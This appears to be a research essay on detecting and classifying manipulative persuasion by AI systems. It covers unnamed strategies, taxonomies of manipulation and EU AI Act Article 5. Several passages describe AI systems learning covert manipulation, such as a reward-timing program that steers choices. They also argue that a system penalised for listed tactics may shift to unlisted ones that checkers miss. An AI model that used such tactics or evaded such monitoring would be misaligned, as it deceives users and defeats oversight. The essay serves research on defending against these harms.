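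In *Change My View?* (2026), a language model read replies on the forum and named the strategies in each one "in one or two words", which produced more than 1,700 phrases. Another pass grouped these into broader categories. The researchers then merged and reorganised the categories and removed any with fewer than ten instances, leaving ten categories. This is a reasonable way to get usable data, but it could miss new strategies, because two words leave little room to describe an unfamiliar strategy and a new one may well be rare. Fong and Grimmer similarly chose the version of their model that gave the clearest features.

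Names can also be wrong. In one of the comparisons that Arnaudo and colleagues ran on job application letters, a set of scores tracked 15 of the 16 planted features, but it tracked one of the 15 under a name that didn't match. The researchers could detect the mismatch because they had planted the features themselves, but nobody would have known about it with real conversations.

The objection is strongest when a language model proposes the differences, because the model can't propose a pattern it can't put into words. It is weaker for sparse autoencoders and AlphaZero, where the computer finds the pattern before anyone describes it. But embeddings come from models trained on human writing, so they may not capture differences that human writers had no reason to care about.

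Researchers can test a pattern before anyone names it. A sparse autoencoder gives every text a score for, say, feature 217, and researchers can check on held-out data whether that score predicts changes of opinion. They can also run an experiment by having a model write many drafts of each message and randomly assigning people to read drafts with high or low scores. If the high-scoring drafts are more persuasive and no listed strategy accounts for the difference, it needs another explanation. But the drafts will also differ in other ways, which are difficult to control for when nobody knows what feature 217 represents. Without that knowledge, researchers also have little idea where else the strategy might work or how to resist it.

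Another reply is to measure how much the name loses. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as whether someone clicked. Call the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature S, and the same difference for the named concept S′. Then

S′ ≥ S − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the named concept)

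Precision is the share of texts with the named concept that also have the feature, and recall is the share of texts with the feature that also have the concept. Suppose texts with a feature get clicks 16 percentage points more often than texts without it, and about 95 per cent of texts lack it. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, δ is at most about 0.105, so the formula guarantees that texts with the named concept get clicks at least 5.5 points more often than texts without it. If either precision or recall falls to 0.8, δ is about 0.21 and the formula no longer guarantees any difference. Movva and colleagues found differences of 9 to 26 points for headlines, so a name has to be very accurate before the formula guarantees much. In practice, a name may preserve far more of the difference than the formula guarantees, and researchers can measure this directly.

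A large loss suggests that the name has missed something, but doesn't show what. The name can also be wrong when the loss is small. If a strategy always appears in messages that also mention a deadline, the name "mentions a deadline" will fit perfectly and still describe the wrong cause. Detecting this error requires new messages that contain the strategy or the deadline without the other.

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters through puzzles and AlphaZero's solutions, without naming or describing the concepts. Researchers could similarly give one group of persuaders messages that are high in an unnamed feature, and another group equally successful messages that are low in it. If the first group then wrote messages that scored higher on the feature and persuaded new receivers better than the second group's, people would have learned a strategy that nobody had put into words.

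Failure would be harder to interpret. The persuaders might need more examples, or might notice the strategy and not trust it. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit. Some strategies may also require too much calculation for any person to use, and a teachability filter would tend to remove those. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by using another AI system for their filter. But they discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and nobody knows whether the strangest ones were among them.

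These replies greatly weaken the objection, because an unfamiliar strategy can show up as an effect that no named strategy explains. They don't settle what researchers should call the strategy, or whether readers of the results would recognise that the nearest familiar name was wrong.

### Strategies that are not in the text

The button program produced no text, so Dezfouli and colleagues had to look for its tactics in simulated games. Searching the individual posts in a feed would also miss the recommender system's part in influencing users.

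To study influence through timing or selection, researchers need a record of every action in order, when it happened, how the receiver responded, and what else the sender could have done. The Old Bailey trials are unusually good material on this last point because researchers can check which evidence the prosecutor never mentioned.

Even in conversation, some patterns appear only in the order of turns. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* reports that its trained persuader asked about the other side's concerns in about 80 per cent of first turns. It then moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment, which peaked in the middle of the conversation. A search that ignored the order of messages would find the questions and the plans but not this progression. However, the researchers chose the five categories they counted, so their results would not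 show a sequence of moves outside those categories.

Without a list, researchers could divide a record into short runs of actions and responses and look for runs that recur before a receiver's behavior changes. Schut and colleagues' method compares whole lines of play, so it already works on sequences and might suit the button program better than any of the methods for text. Validation would follow the same steps, except that researchers would replay the same actions in a different order or at different times instead of rewriting a message.

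## Classifying influence by mechanism or effect

A coder using a list of strategies has to recognise what the sender did. Other schemes classify influence by the psychological process it exploits, by properties of the interaction such as secrecy, or by what happens to the receiver. In principle, these schemes could apply to a tactic nobody has named, but they require other information, which can be just as hard to get.

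### Sorting by psychological process

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes harmful outcomes of persuasion from harm in the process itself. If an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat better and that person then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful even though the process was rational persuasion. Manipulation harms people through the process, because it exploits their biases or misrepresents the facts.

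El-Sayed and colleagues group the persuasive features of AI systems under six mechanisms, listed here from highest to lowest risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, scapegoating, threats |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating emotions |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user |
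| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, decoy options, cherry-picking |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to the user's views |

An advantage of sorting by process is that a new tactic may not need a new category, because many tactics can exploit the same process. The scheme also includes cherry-picking, which describes how the Old Bailey prosecutor left out testimony. Nothing on Wei and colleagues' list covers that omission.

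However, this scheme is also a list. El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics and kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion, so they could not have included a process that nobody had studied. They call the result a starting point. One of the six mechanisms, "manipulative strategies", is itself a list of named tactics. Another, personalisation, is something a system does, and the label doesn't explain why a personalised message works.

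If nobody knows how a tactic works, it can be unclear whether it is manipulation. One example is the altered photographs that made people slightly more likely to see a cat in an omelette. The altered pixels are neither facts nor reasons, so they are not rational persuasion. They may exploit people's sensitivity to statistical patterns in images, but that sensitivity presumably helps people recognise real cats. If we call it a bias only because someone has found a way to exploit it, "bias" becomes a catch-all, as "exploiting weakness" did. We could reasonably leave the case unclassified until experiments identify the cause, but then researchers couldn't use the classification to guide those experiments.

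### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might include, none of which refers to a particular tactic.

Researchers can check whether a system has an incentive to influence people by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If a path from action to reward passes through a person's beliefs or preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. Researchers don't need to know how the system might do this. But the test also picks out systems that people want. For example, a program that chooses mathematics exercises and earns reward when pupils learn has an incentive to change what pupils believe.

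Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does.

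One test, which Hal Ashton based on criminal law, has four conditions. The system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is the difficult condition to apply to a trained system. Some programs calculate explicit forecasts that researchers can inspect, but many only turn inputs into actions. Training may have strengthened an action because it worked, without giving the system any prediction that it would work. Similarly, an orchid that looks like a female bee attracts males without foreseeing anything. Even if a system plans, it may represent the world so differently from us that we don't recognize when it is planning to change someone's mind.

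In another test, based on behaviour, researchers change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence. If it does, the influence is probably not an accident.

Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation creates a different problem. During training, a system might happen to try an action that is covert, harmful and rewarding. Carroll and colleagues think a definition is too broad if it counts a single such accident as manipulation.

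Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A teenager who nags their parents is hard to classify this way, because the parents know what is happening and still have a choice.

Covertness is also hard to measure. People can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking whether it influenced them may encourage them to say yes. Even the engineers may not know how a newly discovered strategy works. Any such strategy is covert to some degree, so we can't use covertness to identify the objectionable ones. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

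Carroll and colleagues cite an account on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Her initial state is a poor baseline for this comparison, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news app keeps them informed. Researchers can instead estimate how people would have changed without the recommender system. But "without" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and people might have become more polarised in any of these cases. Even with a baseline, someone has to decide which changes are harmful.

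### Material distortion in the EU AI Act

The first prohibition in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act combines techniques with effects. It applies to AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

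The original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament proposed adding the other two kinds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Forum also notes that the prohibition applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for strategies that a system discovers, because a company could otherwise argue in its defense that nobody designed them.

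Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the AI system and beyond the company's control. This allowance probably wouldn't cover a strategy the system learned, because that strategy is part of the system. The word "purposefully" is still hard to apply, though. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman suggest interpreting the phrase it appears in through incentives, intent and covertness, which again raises the difficulty of ascribing intent to a trained system.

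The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, cover effects that are merely likely and count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, according to the law firm Freshfields. But they say that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment.

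The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the wording on manipulation unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

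The new prohibitions, by contrast, don't depend on a psychological technique. An inspector can look at an image and ask whether the person in it consented, without knowing how the system made it. But an inspector can't tell from a purchase whether anyone distorted the buyer's decision.

Effects alone can't identify manipulation, because honest advice changes decisions too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses changes in users' beliefs to measure the effect of manipulation. This makes sense in an experiment where researchers have given the AI system a hidden objective, but elsewhere a good argument could produce the same change. The Act avoids this problem by also requiring a manipulative technique, but someone then has to decide which techniques are manipulative.

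There are few examples of how Article 5 works in practice. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of it. In its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission judged that existing prohibitions already covered the most harmful manipulative interfaces and addictive designs. But EU countries told the Commission that they had too few concrete cases to assess how well the prohibitions worked.

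### A schedule of rewards with no message

Dezfouli and colleagues' button program, which steered people by timing small rewards, is hard to classify under any of the three schemes. A betting app could use the same kind of schedule, awarding bonus points to steer customers towards the game on which they lose more money.

El-Sayed and colleagues designed their scheme for systems that produce text, but "alteration of choice environment" fits the schedule fairly well. Placing rewards where people won't find them resembles cherry-picking facts. It is less clear whether the schedule is manipulation, because the rewards are real and people who favour the target button are responding sensibly to misleading evidence. The category also does not specify which susceptibility the timing exploits.

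Under Carroll and colleagues' scheme, the program has an incentive, because it scores a point whenever someone presses the target button. The influence is covert, since people don't see the rewards behind the button they didn't press. Whether there is intent depends on whether we count the training process as part of the system. Training adapted the strategy to each kind of chooser, but the finished programs mostly failed to adapt when Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the choosers.

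The rewards don't look subliminal under Article 5, because people can see each one they receive. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* gives the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique, which is images or text that flash by too quickly for people to notice consciously. But Recital 29 also covers techniques that impair people's choices without their awareness in other ways, and the timing of the rewards might count as one. The button task would still fall outside the prohibition, because a slight preference for one button causes no significant harm.

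The betting app is more likely to fall within it. Recital 29 covers harm that builds up over time, and regular losses could eventually become significant. The company could reply that bonus points are an ordinary commercial practice. Under the recital, such practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with the law.

| Scheme | Button task | Betting app | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
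| Psychological process | Altered choice environment, possibly manipulation | Same | Which susceptibility the timing exploits |
| Properties of the interaction | Incentive and covertness, arguable intent, little harm | Same, but with financial harm | Whether the program foresees its effect |
| Article 5 | Not prohibited | Possibly prohibited | Whether the timing is a manipulative technique |

A regulator would also have to show that the schedule changed people's decisions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 customers would have chosen the costlier game anyway, and 700 choose it under the schedule. The schedule must have changed at least 200 decisions, but nobody can tell which customers made them. Article 5 helps because it covers effects on groups as well as individuals. The regulator still needs a good estimate of how many customers would have chosen the game anyway, and the company is best placed to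 compare choices with and without the schedule.

### Why keep named strategies?

A checker can often find a threat or a false claim of expertise in a single conversation, without a comparison group, so named strategies are often more practical to use than the other schemes.

People can also learn to recognise tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether an interface that tells users about manipulation during a conversation can counter its effects. A warning that names a tactic gives users something much more specific to look for than "this system may be materially distorting your behaviour".

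Auditors can test for named strategies too. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Auditors can also try to provoke a particular tactic, such as gaslighting, and record how often they succeed. Such tests could help companies meet the Commission's guidelines, which call for "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable manipulation.

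Finally, engineers can penalise named strategies during training. Wei and colleagues cut misaligned strategies by more than half this way. But engineers can't train a classifier on examples of a strategy that nobody has identified.

### Could penalties lead to unlisted strategies?

A system penalised for listed strategies may move to unlisted ones, which is the main argument against relying only on a list. Suppose a listed tactic would raise the juror's probability of guilt by 0.4 and an unlisted tactic by 0.2. After Wei and colleagues' penalty of 0.3, the listed tactic yields a reward of 0.1 and the unlisted one still yields 0.2. Training would then favour the unlisted tactic, although it is only half as persuasive.

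The same arithmetic favours honest argument, which is the purpose of the penalty. The outcome depends on which unpenalised methods the system tries during training and how well each works. If honest arguments work best, the penalty may do what the engineers want.

Asking people to rate the system's replies won't necessarily reveal the tactics missing from the list. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that raters may not notice manipulation, or may even reward it because a tactic such as flattery has worked on them.

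Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for recommender systems. Long-horizon rewards are partly meant to reduce clickbait, but they could encourage slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

Both arguments are predictions. Because Wei and colleagues looked only for strategies on their list, the shift remains an inference for their prosecutors.

Researchers could test the prediction by penalising six of the 11 misaligned strategies and only counting the other five. If those five became more common than in a prosecutor trained with no penalties, the system would have moved from penalised strategies to unpenalised ones. If they became less common, the penalty would also have reduced strategies it didn't target.

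This test would still miss tactics that nobody can name. To look for them, researchers could give a fresh copy of the juror all the evidence and compare its verdict with the persuaded juror's. If the fresh juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and the persuaded one put it at 0.82, something in the prosecutor's messages would have made a large difference, even if the checker had found no listed strategy. Some difference is normal because prosecutors argue one side, so researchers would also need an honest prosecutor for comparison. This method would be hard to use outside a game like this one, because a complete set of evidence is rarely available.
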